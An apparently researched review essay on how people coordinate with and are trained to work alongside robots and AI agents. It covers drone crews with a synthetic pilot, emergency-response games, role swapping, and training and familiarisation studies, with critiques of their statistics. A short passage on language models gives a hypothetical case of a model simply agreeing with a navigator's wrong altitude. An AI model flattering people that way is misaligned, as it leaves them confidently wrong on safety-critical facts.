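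Willingness to adapt is also not a stable trait that a robot could learn once and rely on afterwards. In a follow-up, people met the robot in a hallway and had to decide who would move aside. Of those who had insisted on their own way with the table, 79% insisted again, but only half of those who had adapted earlier did so in the hallway.

### Learning about a robot without doing its job

In another of Nikolaidis's experiments, people learned what a robot could do just by watching it. Sixty people cleared bottles from a table with a robot that could not lift one of the bottles unless the person emptied it first. The people did not know this. One version of the robot deliberately tried and failed to lift that bottle in the first round, giving up some points to show its partner the problem. By the second of three rounds, 73% of its partners were emptying the right bottle, and by the third all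 of them were.

The other version was programmed on the assumption that people would learn everything they needed from the robot's first action. It began with the easy bottle, so people learned nothing about the full one. Over the three rounds, the robot that failed on purpose earned 42% or 52% more points, depending on whether the robots could detect what their partners had learned.

This is close to positional modelling. It is also better evidence of human learning than the drilling experiment, because people changed what they did in response to a specific fact about the robot. However, this experiment did not compare watching with swapping roles, so it can't show which works better.

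People can also learn from feedback about their own misunderstandings. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, asked 150 people to teach a virtual robot a puzzle by showing it sets of tokens. Each person wrote down what they were trying to teach, and a language model compared this with what the robot had learned. For example, someone might want to teach "different shapes and colors" but choose tokens with three colours and only two shapes, so the robot learns only about colour. People who received feedback on such mismatches taught the robot better than people who were told only how well it performed or who received no feedback.

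This result concerns teaching a robot, and working alongside one may be different. But it suggests that it is worth correcting a person's mental model of a robot directly, rather than relying on role-swapping to correct it.

### Swapping roles during the work itself

Some recent studies let people and machines swap or divide up roles during the task, not in training beforehand. Unlike cross-training, this is a way of allocating work and doesn't necessarily teach the people or machines anything.

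Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, studied 21 chess players who each teamed up with an AI for a game. On every turn, one partner chose the type of piece to move and the other chose the move. The human players decided which role to take, and switched roles on 405 of 1,167 moves.

Moves after a switch were worse. They lost the team an average of 0.79 pawns by a strong chess program's evaluation, compared with 0.60 when players kept the same role. The study doesn't show that switching made anyone play worse, however. Players chose when to switch, and their eyes moved around the board more beforehand, which may mean that they were already uncertain. The AI also made the move whenever the player chose the piece, so some of the errors were its own.

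The players' reasons for switching roles are more relevant to cross-training. Some switched to learn about their partner. One let the AI choose the piece when the right choice was obvious, to see whether it would detect a threat to a piece. Another lost a knight because of an early mistake by the AI and afterwards preferred to choose the piece, which limited the damage the AI could do. These players used the roles to build and act on a mental model of the AI, much as cross-training is supposed to help people do.

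*Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes similar flexibility in physical work. People assemble shapes from flat pieces next to a robot. In one condition, they can contribute whenever they like while the system adjusts the robot's activities to the state of the work. In the other, the system assigns activities to both the person and the robot. The researchers record both completion time and human idle time, so they can check whether less waiting also means faster work.

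Neither design tests whether practising both roles improves later teamwork. Such a test would require some of the chess players to practise both roles and others to practise only one. Everyone would then play another game in a fixed role with the same AI partner.

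## How do teams coordinate when one member is an autonomous agent?

Teams with an autonomous agent sometimes perform as well as all-human teams or better, but their members may share less information with each other. In one experiment, drone crews with a program as pilot scored about as well as crews with a novice human pilot, although they took longer on each target. In an emergency-response game, mixed teams clearly beat all-human ones, but the agents could see everything they needed without asking. Agents can also change how the people in a team talk to each other. It is less clear whether they reduce anyone's workload.

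### A program as the drone pilot

In *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016) compared three kinds of crew at the simulated drone station, with ten crews of each kind. Every crew had a novice navigator and a novice photographer. In the first kind, the pilot was also a novice. In the second, the pilot was an experimenter who knew the job well, and in the third, it was a program built on ACT-R, a computer model of human memory, attention and skill. The experimenter followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right times. In *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) report what appears to be the same experiment, so the two papers should not count as separate confirmations.

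The program had a 58,000-word vocabulary and could handle misspellings, but it had trouble with people's phrasing, so the researchers gave the navigator and the photographer a template for their messages.

| Average | Program as pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score (out of 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score (out of 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
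| Observers' rating of teamwork (1–5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |

Cooke and colleagues conclude that crews with the program performed as well as crews with a novice pilot. The crews with the program scored 44 points higher on average, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.18), and the data are consistent with anything from about 20 points worse to 110 points better. The program itself flew significantly worse than the novice pilots, and its crews took significantly longer to get a good photograph after reaching a target.

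The comparison of team scores may also make the program look better than it was. In four of its 50 missions, the program stopped interacting with its teammates. The researchers replaced those scores with statistical estimates, but a real crew would lose the photographs if its pilot stopped responding.

The program did much better with other software than with people. In 120 test runs with simple simulated teammates, it scored 889, well above the novice pilots' average. With human teammates, it averaged 608. Technical faults may explain some of the drop, since the program's scores varied about three times as much as the novices'. The drop also fits the researchers' prediction that the program would do better independently than as part of a team.

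### Who volunteered information, and who had to ask?

Researchers who study these crews call volunteering information "pushing" and requesting it "pulling". Crews with the program pushed less. Lyons and colleagues consider this important because effective crews push more than they pull, which suggests that they anticipate each other's needs. Members of crews with the program gave an average of 14.9 updates on their own status, compared with 19.3 in crews with a novice pilot and 25.5 in crews with an expert.

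Cooke and colleagues go further and say that the crews with the program pulled more than they pushed. Their counts don't clearly support this:

| Questions about teammates' status | First mission | Last mission |
|---|---|---|
| Program as pilot | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Novice pilot | 14.2 | 7.4 |
| Expert pilot | 17.9 | 12.7 |

The crews with the program asked the fewest questions of this kind. They repeated requests more often, but only 0.71 times on average, compared with 0.47 in crews with a novice pilot. These categories don't cover every message, but they suggest that the crews exchanged less information of both kinds. The template may have contributed, because people who have to phrase everything in a fixed way probably ask fewer casual questions.

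These figures also show that the anticipation ratio can mislead in a mixed team. Dividing status updates by the average number of questions in the first and last missions gives about 2.6 for crews with the program, 1.8 for those with a novice and 1.7 for those with an expert. The crews with the program rank best at anticipating on this measure only because they asked so few questions.

In all-human crews, members asked fewer questions about status as they gained experience, almost half as many in crews with a novice pilot. We would expect this if people learn what their teammates need and send it unprompted. In crews with the program, the number of questions hardly changed, but it was already so low that it had little room to fall. This is therefore weak evidence that people can't learn to coordinate implicitly with a program.

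### Dealing with surprises

During the missions, the experimenters introduced "roadblocks", such as a target that was not in the original plan. The odds of overcoming a roadblock were about four times as high with an expert pilot as with a novice, and about seven times as high as with the program. The difference between the program and the novices was not significant.

The review *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* draws a stronger conclusion from research on remotely piloted aircraft. It reports that mixed teams score significantly lower on coordinated awareness of a situation and struggle to reorganise when they face something new, and it attributes the lower scores to the agents' lack of anticipation. This is plausible, because a human pilot who hears about a new target may realise that the photographer hasn't, whereas a program will pass the news on only if its designers provided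 for it. But in the experiment by Cooke and colleagues, novice human pilots also handled surprises badly, so some of the difficulty came from inexperience.

The navigators and photographers who worked with the expert pilot were as inexperienced as those in the other crews, but their pilot asked for the right information at the right moment. Cooke and colleagues suggest that an agent could do the same and so teach a crew to coordinate while it works. The expert also flew better, though, so the script may not fully explain these crews' results.

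### When people only believe the pilot is a program

Crews may coordinate differently with a program because of what it does or because of what people expect from it. To study expectations alone, Cooke and colleagues ran 20 crews in which all three members were human. They told the navigator and photographer in half of the crews that the pilot was a program, and those in the other half that the pilot was a person at another location. Demir, McNeese and Cooke used the same kind of deception in *The Impact of Perceived Autonomous Agents on Dynamic Team Behaviors*.

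Believing that a teammate was a program made no detectable difference to most of what the researchers measured. Team scores (256 with a supposed program and 259 with a known human) and teamwork quality were almost identical. The members' Pathfinder networks of the task were about equally similar and equally accurate in both groups. The networks did not become significantly more similar or accurate between the first mission and the fifth, even though the teams' scores improved. This fits the view that a team can learn to coordinate without its members' taskwork models converging.

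The researchers also looked at the timing of messages. For each target, the navigator should send the limits (I), then the pilot and photographer should negotiate a speed and altitude (N), and finally the photographer should report whether the picture was good (F). The coordination score compares the times of these three events:

κ = (F − I) / (F − N)

Suppose the navigator sends the limits at 0 seconds, the negotiation takes place at 60 and the photographer reports at 90. The score is then 90/30 = 3. If the navigator sends the limits at 70 seconds, after the negotiation, the score is 20/30 = 0.67. A score below 1 means that the limits arrived too late to guide the negotiation. The researchers again found no significant difference between the two groups in how stable this score was from target to target.

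People did seem to treat a supposed program differently in some ways. Crews that believed their pilot was a program made 696 suggestions to one another, compared with 511 in the other crews, though the difference was not statistically significant. Nearly all of the 696 came from the navigator and the photographer, which Cooke and colleagues interpret as a desire to control the automation. The evidence that people liked the supposed program is stronger. They rated it a better team member than the other crews rated their human pilot, and were keener to work with it again.

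The deception may not have worked well. When the experimenters asked afterwards, 90% of those who had been told the pilot was a program said they had suspected it was human. The question was leading, so some may have become suspicious only when they read it. But if many people disbelieved the story during the missions, that would help explain why it made so little difference.

*What Happens When Humans Believe Their Teammate is an AI?* describes a similar deception with 46 all-human teams. In interviews afterwards, participants described their teammates and teamwork differently depending on how many agents they thought they had worked with.

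### When the agent doesn't need to talk

In *Who/What is My Teammate?*, McNeese, Schelble and colleagues (2021) tested agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward). Three players ran the police, fire and hazardous-materials services of a fictional city. Many events needed more than one service, sometimes in a particular order. A tanker collision, for example, required a squad car, a fire truck and a chemical truck. The researchers compared teams in which agents filled none, one, two or all three of the roles and people filled the rest, with ten teams of each kind.

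The all-agent teams scored highest and the all-human teams lowest. The two kinds of mixed team fell in between, with about the same score.

This comparison is largely between experts and beginners. The agents' model had trained on the game for 200,000 rounds, while the people read a page of instructions, watched some short videos and played for 25 minutes. Replacing a beginner with a human expert would probably have raised the team's score too.

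Coordination was also easier for the agents than for the drone pilot. They couldn't use the chat window, but the software showed them the location of every event and vehicle. If a chemical truck had to follow a squad car, the agent could see the squad car arrive. A drone pilot that communicates badly may never get the altitude limits. So an agent that can't talk may be a good teammate in one task and a poor one in another.

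People in mixed teams did not feel they shared much understanding with their teammates. In a survey about shared knowledge, trust and interaction, all-human teams scored 75 out of 100, while teams with one agent scored 44 and teams with two scored 43. McNeese and colleagues say the mixed teams scored 58% lower, but they actually scored about 42% lower, which is about 58% of the all-human teams' score.

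Some of that drop is unsurprising. One questionnaire item was "my teammates consistently demonstrate effective listening skills". An agent that can't chat will score badly on it even if it sends every truck to the right place on time.

Among the 30 teams with human members, those that reported more interaction had lower scores. The all-human teams reported the most shared understanding and had the lowest scores, perhaps because they had no expert agent. This difference between team types could alone produce the correlation, even if interaction did no harm. To find out whether interaction helps or harms, the researchers would have to compare teams with the same composition.

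Because feelings and performance can diverge like this, measuring both alongside mental models is useful. *Let's Think Together!* (Schelble, Flathmann and colleagues, 2022), for example, measured shared mental models, performance and trust in human-agent teams. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of the wider literature that reports lower trust, weaker shared cognition and more coordination problems in teams with an AI than in all-human teams.

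Low trust may result from poor performance as well as cause it. In *Understanding the role of trust in human-autonomy teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2019), a person posed as the autonomous member of a drone crew. People in low-performing crews trusted the supposed agent less than people in better crews did. A navigator who distrusts the agent might coordinate badly with it, but would also have good reason to distrust it if the crew kept missing photographs.

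### An AI newcomer joins the team

In most of these experiments, the agent is on the team from the start. *Leading Teams in the Digital Age* (Larson, 2021), a Northwestern University dissertation, studied what happens when an agent joins an existing team. Sixty-three small teams, with 149 people in total, did one round of problem-solving and creative tasks on their own, then two more with "Vero". They believed Vero was an AI, but a person operated it behind an animated display, using prepared prompts.

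Larson randomly assigned Vero to help teams with the problem itself (taskwork), with how they worked together (teamwork), or with both. Teams responded less well when Vero helped only with teamwork. They did not object to the teamwork help when Vero also helped with the problem, so Larson concludes that they disliked the lack of help with taskwork.

Teams also had to revise their transactive memory, their knowledge of who knows what, to include the new AI member. Larson found that people's expectations of the AI influenced how this knowledge developed, and that communication depended on how good the knowledge was. At the drone station, for example, a crew that expects a new program to have all the altitude limits may stop sending them, even if it doesn't have them.

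The random assignment supports conclusions about which kind of help teams prefer. But every team received Vero after the first round, so the experiment can't separate the effect of adding an agent from the effect of practice. Vero could also rely on a person to judge when to speak, which real agents have found difficult.

### Does an agent change how people talk to each other?

An agent may affect a team even when people are not talking to it. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) tested this by having 97 people use ChatGPT to answer customer complaints. The experimenters told ChatGPT to be warm and empathetic with some people and formal with others. Afterwards, each person discussed the work face to face with an experimenter who didn't know which version the person had used.

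People reused their own version's vocabulary slightly more than chance would predict. An average utterance contained 3.00 words from the version they had used, compared with 2.79 from what somebody in the other group had seen. This difference, about one extra word in every five utterances, was statistically significant, and the comparison rules out words that both groups would pick up from the task. But these people had worked alone, so the result does not show that a team coordinated differently.

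A second experiment by Riedl and colleagues did involve teams. Twenty groups of three or four people solved a puzzle about treasure chests by video call, and a "Puzzle Master" interrupted at fixed times with recorded messages. The Puzzle Master couldn't respond to anything, so it was a script rather than an autonomous agent. Its messages were either helpful or unhelpful, and were spoken in a human or robotic voice.

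Recorded messages about an object led teams to talk about that object more. Teams also became more likely to use the recording's name for the main objects, by 6 percentage points overall and by 15 when the voice was human and the messages were helpful. Shared names can make coordination easier, and so can a shared focus, unless it is on something irrelevant.

The evidence on shared mental models is harder to interpret. After the puzzle, participants rated how much their team agreed on strategy. Riedl and colleagues report that unhelpful messages in a human voice disrupted this agreement, while unhelpful messages in a robotic voice were associated with more agreement. They suggest that teams found it easier to treat the robotic voice as an outsider and unite against it. In the surveys, 77% of participants did not consider the AI a team member.

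However, the published statistics for this result are inconsistent, because the reported F value of 5.5 would give a p-value of about 0.002, not 0.041. The test also seems to treat the 69 people as independent, although teammates had just spent 40 minutes together. Because every team heard the recordings, the experiment compares kinds of AI and can't show whether having an AI at all improves or damages a shared mental model.

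### Does an agent remove work or add it?

An agent that does part of a job can also create work for its teammates. Suppose a program takes over a task that takes the navigator 40 seconds per target. The navigator now spends 15 seconds putting the limits into a form the program accepts and 10 seconds checking that it has responded. If the program misinterprets one message in five, and each mistake takes 90 seconds to sort out, mistakes add an average of 18 seconds per target, which brings the navigator's total to 43 seconds.

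Lou, Lu and colleagues argue in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (2025) that agents require more thought and coordination from human team members, who have to adapt as roles change. They also suggest that agents are less of a social and emotional burden than human teammates. Both may be true, since a navigator doesn't have to worry about offending a program but may have to think harder about whether it has interpreted a message correctly.

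Tanjim, St. George and colleagues (2025), in *Help or Hindrance*, found that simple help from a robot can reduce reported workload. In their main experiment, 84 people in small teams practised resuscitating a manikin in a simulated hospital room. A robotic cart held their supplies, and a hidden operator used it to tell them which drawer to open and when to give medication. Each team tried three versions:

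| Finding supplies | Medication reminders | Reported workload |
|---|---|---|
| Speech ("Drawer 1") | Flashing lights | Lowest |
| Flashing lights | Speech | In between |
| No help | No help | Highest |

The cart worked best when it gave people a small amount of information that they could use immediately. In a pilot study, it said "Kindly open drawer 1", and people started searching the drawers before it finished. For the main experiment, the researchers shortened the phrase and numbered the drawers. People who aren't near the cart may also miss its lights.

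This result is limited because the researchers measured workload and opinions of the robot, not how well the team members coordinated with one another. Also, the operator could listen to the conversation and decide when help was needed, so an autonomous cart might interrupt at worse moments.

Reported workload can also change when the work stays the same. In the experiment by Cooke and colleagues with all-human crews, those who had heard that their pilot was a program reported less workload by the last mission than the others did, although both groups had human pilots and did the same task. People may have felt less pressure because they thought a machine was handling part of the job, and the same could happen with a real agent. A questionnaire should therefore not be the only evidence that an agent has saved anyone work.

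### Supervising agents and sharing out the work

Workload changes again when one person supervises several vehicles. If each drone needs 20 seconds of attention every two minutes, one operator can handle at most six, with no time for anything else. If greater autonomy meant that each drone needed attention only every four minutes, the maximum would rise to twelve. In practice, the limit is lower because several drones may need help at once. *Teammates Instead of Tools* points out that changing a drone's level of autonomy also changes how it communicates its status, so the operator has to learn a new way of coordinating as well as a new division of work.

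*Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration* (Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies that conflict on whether more autonomy makes an agent a better teammate. In some, people found highly autonomous agents easier to work with, while in another, they considered a moderate level most effective. People with low spatial ability gained the most from extra autonomy. For example, an operator who struggles to picture the positions of six drones would probably benefit more than others if the drones navigated themselves.

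An agent might also help by detecting who is overloaded. Gupta and colleagues describe research in which a system monitored team members for excessive workload and prompted them to shift tasks among themselves. The prompts could lead to backup behaviour that a busy crew would otherwise miss, although they would also take some attention.

### Do mixed teams anticipate more when they are busy?

The comparison of human and synthetic pilots doesn't test this, because every mission had 11 or 12 targets. The experiment on people's expectations provides limited evidence, because Cooke and colleagues raised the number of targets from 11 to 20 in its fifth mission. The crews did not send more messages, averaging 107 in the fourth mission and 102 in the fifth. The pattern was similar whether or not they believed the pilot was a program.

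Over the five missions, the crews also gave more status updates, and their questions about status tended to decline. This looks like a shift towards implicit coordination, but the busiest mission was also the last, when the crews had more practice, and they may not have reached all 20 targets. Every pilot was human, so the result shows at most that believing the pilot is a program does not prevent the shift, not that a real program would respond by volunteering more information.

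None of these experiments combines different levels of workload with training in shared mental models, so they can't test whether shared models protect a mixed team's performance most when the team is busy, which is the theory's central prediction. Kargarnovin and colleagues reviewed 104 studies of people working with AI and found that researchers most often studied performance, then trust, and less often team processes. They call for more studies that follow teams over time and in real workplaces.

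### Which problems remain with language models?

The ACT-R drone pilot's difficulty with ordinary language now looks like a limitation of the technology of its time, and a new agent may well misunderstand people less often. Riedl and colleagues let people type whatever they liked to ChatGPT, and a current crew would have little need for a message template.

The pilot has to understand messages and also notice when something is missing or unclear. The older model GPT-4.1 did little of the latter in the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues. A similar weakness held back the synthetic pilot's crews. In both cases, the people had to do most of the work of keeping everyone informed.

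Language models may also bring a problem the older program did not have. Lou and colleagues warn that these models can be too accommodating and so give people false confidence. Suppose a tired navigator types "we're still at 2,000 feet, right?" when the aircraft is at 3,000. The ACT-R pilot might not have understood the question, and the navigator would have had to ask again. A language model that simply agreed would leave the navigator sure of the wrong altitude, with no reason to check.

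## What training prepares people to work with autonomous agents?

Training people to exchange information at the right time has the best evidence so far. In an experiment with drone crews, it made teams faster and helped them recover when a supposed agent failed. People can learn more about an agent from explanations or practice with it, but this has rarely improved the team's results much. Few researchers have tried cross-training people with an AI agent, and it is unclear what learning an agent's job would involve.

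### Which doubts have dated?

The National Academies' *Training Human-AI Teams* (2022) left open whether methods that work for human teams suit teams that include AI. The committee asked researchers to adapt procedural training, cross-training and perturbation training to mixed teams, then test whether each is feasible and improves teamwork and performance. It also described the results of these methods in human teams as consistently positive. That overstates the evidence for cross-training, so if cross-training fails in teams with agents, the failure might not be due to the agents.

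Among other concerns, the committee noted that agents could not fully understand natural language, which made it hard to train a team together. That is much less of an obstacle now. Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people to human-human or human-AI teams that made advertisements. The human-AI teams produced 50% more advertisements per worker and better text, but the human-human teams produced better images.

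The committee also thought that agents did not understand basic ideas about teamwork, and advised trainers to focus on taskwork until agents did. That view is now partly out of date, because a language model can explain why a pilot needs the altitude limits early. But it may still fail to request them when they are missing.

People often expect an AI teammate to be at least as good as a human one, so they need to learn what it can't do. They also have more to learn than in an all-human team, because they must understand their own role, the agent, how to interact with it and how to work with their human teammates. Developers keep changing agents, so a course can go out of date even when the job stays the same.

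### Training for coordination or for trust

*The Impact of Training on Human-Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (2021) compares two kinds of training. Thirty teams of three flew a simulated drone, with a person posing as the autonomous member of each team. Some teams had coordination training, in which one member's well-timed messages were meant to teach the others when to share information. Others had trust calibration training, which emphasised the agent's shortcomings, and the rest had control training. During the missions, the experimenters introduced failures of both the automation and the agent.

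Teams with coordination training had higher anticipation ratios, photographed targets faster and overcame more of the agent's failures. Their speed suggests that the information they volunteered was useful, whereas a higher ratio alone could mean only that people had stopped asking questions. Teams with trust calibration training reported steadier trust in the agent but performed no better than the control teams.

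Warning people about an agent's weaknesses may not tell them what to do about those weaknesses. A navigator who has heard that the program flying the drone sometimes misses messages is less likely to give up on the program altogether when it misses one. But someone still has to notice that the drone isn't climbing and send the altitude again. Coordination training gives people practice at such exchanges.

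The result also supports an earlier suggestion by Cooke and colleagues that an agent could teach a crew to coordinate by communicating well itself. However, the "agent" was a person, who could presumably time messages better than many programs. Also, only about ten teams received each kind of training, if the experimenters divided the teams evenly.

### Guiding people's practice

People may not use an agent at all unless somebody shows them how. In *Scaffolded versus Self-Paced Training for Human-Agent Teams*, Wu, Lange and colleagues (2024) had eight volunteers design railway lines in a virtual-reality game, with an agent that carried out spoken requests. Four practised however they liked, while an experimenter guided the other four, first telling them which tasks to give the agent and when. In a second session, the guided group had to make a request every 30 seconds.

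In the test sessions that followed, all four people with guided practice used the agent, about once for every twelve actions of their own. Only one of the other four did. Even if the training made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about one time in seven, so the result is only suggestive. Five more people later had guided practice, and all of them used the agent. But guided practice did not help people deliver more passengers.

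The same group's later paper, *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming* (Lange, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), again found that guided practice led to much more robust teaming, and this time those teams also tended to score higher. An analysis after the experiment suggested that using the agent had the greatest effect in the most critical periods of the game. Trainers should therefore not judge success by how often people use the agent, since a navigator might delegate easy work on a quiet mission but forget the agent on a busy one.

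Too much guidance can also get in the way. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) studied 194 pairs of employees at the retailer Gap Inc., who had to write a plan with Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. Half could work however they wanted, while the others had to meet online, discuss the plan and have Copilot draft it from the transcript.

| | Chose how to work | Followed the procedure |
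|---|---|---|
| Pairs that produced a plan | 93 of 97 | 71 of 97 |
| Average quality (out of 22) | 15.6 | 10.7 |

The procedure took time, and many pairs assigned to it never managed to meet. Even those that followed it as intended scored lower on average than the pairs that chose their own method. But all the pairs with the procedure worked in the afternoon and all the others in the morning, though Farach and colleagues think tiredness is unlikely to explain such a large difference. An AI also graded the plans, and it tended to give longer documents higher scores.

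Later that day, the employees who had followed the procedure learned to treat Copilot as a "thought partner", while the others had ordinary training in its features. The two groups' average scores on an individual task did not differ significantly (18.1 and 17.3 out of 20), but a benefit would have been hard to detect because 68% of all documents received full marks. Copilot is also closer to a tool than to an agent with its own role, so these results apply only loosely to mixed teams.

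### Telling people about the agent

Lancaster and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 competitive gamers, most of whom favoured cross-training for human-AI teams. Gamers know a good deal about practising as a team, so their opinion is a reason to test the method, but it is not evidence that the method works, because people can enjoy or value training that does not improve their results.

The shallowest form of cross-training, positional clarification, would mean telling people what the agent does, what information it needs and where it fails. Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) tested something similar with 60 people in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*. Each person flew an aircraft alongside a rule-based agent in a simulated surveillance mission. Each pair earned points for identifying targets and weapons, but could identify a weapon only by flying within its range. The agent's aircraft withstood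 damage better, so it made sense to give the agent the dangerous work.

Twenty people read a six-page description of the agent, twenty had a practice round with it, and twenty received only basic instructions. They then played four rounds:

| | Read the description | Practised with the agent | Basic instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score per round | 1,287 | 1,295 | 1,275 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 140 | 253 | 236 |
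| Quiz on the agent's behaviour (out of 3) | 1.85 | 1.84 | 1.50 |

Neither the average scores nor the quiz results differed significantly. The first two groups were quicker to send the agent after weapons, but the third group began to do the same in later rounds. Familiarisation therefore helped people find a sensible strategy sooner, which might matter more on a mission they fly only once.

The description also led many readers to rely too heavily on a true fact about the agent. They gave it all the dangerous work. This kept their own aircraft safe and usually earned them about 1,300 points, but they would have had to identify some weapons themselves to finish early and win a large bonus.

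Describing an agent to people helps less when its rules are complicated. Bowers and colleagues' agent favoured one quarter of the map only if that quarter had at least seven more unidentified targets than any other. When a quiz question described a difference of six, only 45% of those who had read the description of the agent answered correctly. Most participants considered the agent's formulas too complex to use during the game. They found it more useful to know roughly how the agent chose targets and what it did better than they did.

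A trainer may not have an exact rule for when a language model will fail. A developer can report that the model sometimes loses track of a changed plan, but may not be able to say which changes will cause this. People would need examples as well as a list of limits.

### Watching the agent work

Positional modelling would let people watch the agent doing its job. They can then see habits that a description leaves out, but they may misinterpret what they see. In *Design and Effects of Co-Learning in Human-AI Teams* (van den Bosch, van Zoelen and colleagues, 2025), 45 people worked with a simulated robot partner to rescue earthquake victims. The robot sheltered in a doorway before each earthquake, and some people thought it was doing nothing.

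Twenty-two participants had to learn from experience alone. The other 23 also received prompts. The robot might say that it was sheltering or ask the person to walk to a doorway, and headquarters might ask why the robot was standing still. Afterwards, the researchers tested what people had learned:

| What people knew | With prompts | Without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| How to tell that an earthquake was coming | 18 of 23 | 8 of 22 |
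| Where the robot would shelter | 23 of 23 | 12 of 22 |
| Where to shelter themselves | 20 of 23 | 9 of 22 |

The prompts helped people interpret what they saw. Earthquakes also hit the prompted group less often (8.5 times on average, versus 11.1), but no other measure of performance differed significantly. The prompted group reported more mental effort and did not feel that the collaboration went more smoothly.

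These results don't refute the theory that shared mental models help. The theory predicts the largest benefit when a team is busy, and participants felt little or no time pressure. Some of the knowledge was also about the task rather than the robot. For example, people in an earthquake need to know that a doorway is safe whether or not they have a robot partner.

There is some evidence that watching a language-model agent work also helps. In an online experiment with a ChatGPT-based teammate, this kind of training, called positional modelling, improved trust, team effectiveness and people's understanding of how they and the AI depended on each other.

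Watching a program work is a poor way to learn about its rare failures. If it misreads one target in 200, someone who watches it handle 20 has only about a 10% chance of seeing a mistake. A trainer can solve this by choosing examples that include failures, but people may then think failures are common unless they are also told the actual rate.

Agents can also fail in ways people wouldn't expect from a human. A navigator who sees a human pilot handle a difficult approach can reasonably assume the pilot will manage an easy one. A program might fly the difficult approach perfectly and then miss a simple instruction because the instruction was split across messages. A demonstration for new crews should therefore include easy cases the agent gets wrong as well as hard ones it gets right.

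### Doing the agent's job

In positional rotation, a person would temporarily do the agent's job. Some of what they learned would carry over to working with the agent, because a drone takes the same time to climb whether a person or a program flies it.

Rotation teaches people about a role, but they also need to know about the teammate who fills it. In a human team, doing a teammate's job teaches something about both. If a navigator practicing the pilot's job finds it hard to read messages during a climb, a human pilot probably does too. A program may read easily during a climb but be confused by a phrase that any person would understand, so the navigator could finish the training with a good understanding of piloting but a poor understanding of the program.

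Some agents do jobs that no person can take over. Sorting a few dozen images by hand, for example, would teach someone little about how a program scans thousands a minute. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), in *TG of the Month*, points to human-animal teams as an alternative to treating AI teammates like people. A dog handler can't learn to follow a scent, but can learn how the dog behaves when it finds one and when it is tired. Similarly, a drone crew could learn what signs, if any, the program gives when it is uncertain.

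Trainers could also give people only the agent's information without asking them to match its abilities. For example, a navigator could try to plan the autonomous pilot's next move using only the messages and files it receives. If the crew changed the target in conversation but never updated the file, the navigator would quickly discover what was missing. This exercise could work even for jobs that a person would do far too slowly to take over from the agent. It would teach people what the agent needs from them, which is the part of interpositional knowledge most useful for anticipation. Researchers would still have to test whether it improves teamwork.

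Swapping roles can also teach the agent about the person, as it did with the drilling robot. That may be worthwhile in itself. But to find out whether the people have learned anything, a trainer should test them with a copy of the agent that has not learned their preferences.

### When an update changes the agent

An overnight update can make people's knowledge of a program out of date, as in the earlier example of the drone photographer, whereas a human pilot usually flies much the same after a week's leave. Experienced users could be at a disadvantage after an update because they have more habits to unlearn and less reason to check for changes.

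Anthropic's *practical ways to get started*, part of a course on human-agent teams, recommends extending trust gradually and separately for each kind of task. Once an agent has done a task well several times in a row, people can give it more tasks of that kind. The course also recommends a weekly review of what is working. This is advice from a company that sells agents, not evidence that the method works, but it usefully recognizes that people need to update their knowledge of the agent regularly.

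Seeing an agent succeed several times in a row is a weak test if mistakes are serious. An agent that fails on one task in five will complete five in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). A crew would need to check 14 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing such an agent fail at least once. The crew would have to start counting again after any update that might affect the task.

General teamwork skills should stay useful longer than knowledge of one version of an agent. A navigator who has learned to confirm that the pilot received an altitude can do so with any pilot, human or program. *Teaming Up With an AI Agent* (2026) describes a study of whether training can efficiently teach people the teamwork skills they need to work with AI agents. A useful test of such training would change the agent between practice and the mission. If people trained in general skills then did better than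 people who had studied the old version in detail, trainers would have good reason to teach those skills first.

### Practising with an agent to work with people

People can also practice with agents before they work in human teams. Chestnut Chang, Jensen and colleagues tested this at MIT with 52 volunteers playing a restaurant game (*Asynchronous Training of Mixed-Role Human Actors in a Partially Observable Environment*, 2025). A waiter recommends dishes without knowing which ingredients are left, and a chef cooks without knowing what the customers want. Each player has to learn how the other makes decisions.

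New waiters trained for 75 minutes with a human chef, an agent that imitated human chefs, or an agent that followed programmed rules. A fourth group had no training. During training, pairs with a human chef scored highest and pairs with the imitating agent scored lowest. All four groups then played with human chefs they had not met, and their performance did not differ significantly, even between trained and untrained waiters.

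This does not show that an agent is as good a practice partner as a person, because practice with a person showed no benefit in the experiment. The reported statistics imply that the test included 33 waiters, or about eight in each group, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. Chestnut Chang and colleagues let trainees watch replays of the chef's work during training but not during the test, so the trainees may have learned to rely on the replays. The researchers added the untrained group afterwards, which further weakens the comparison with that group.

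The National Academies committee wanted to know whether methods from human teams prepare people to work with agents. The MIT experiment tests whether practice with agents prepares people to work with humans, so even a clear success would not have answered the committee's question. A program that imitates human chefs well might be excellent practice for working with humans but teach people nothing about the odd failures of the agents they will meet at work.

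Some skills seem to matter with both human and AI partners. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) had people lead AI agents in solving problems, and also repeatedly assigned the same people at random to lead human teams. Those who did well with the agents tended to improve the performance of their human teams. Good leaders of both asked more questions and took turns more in conversation. But they also scored higher on tests of social and fluid intelligence, so the same abilities may help people lead both, even if practice with one doesn't improve their leadership of the other. To test whether practice transfers, researchers would have to train some of the leaders with agents and see whether their human teams improved.
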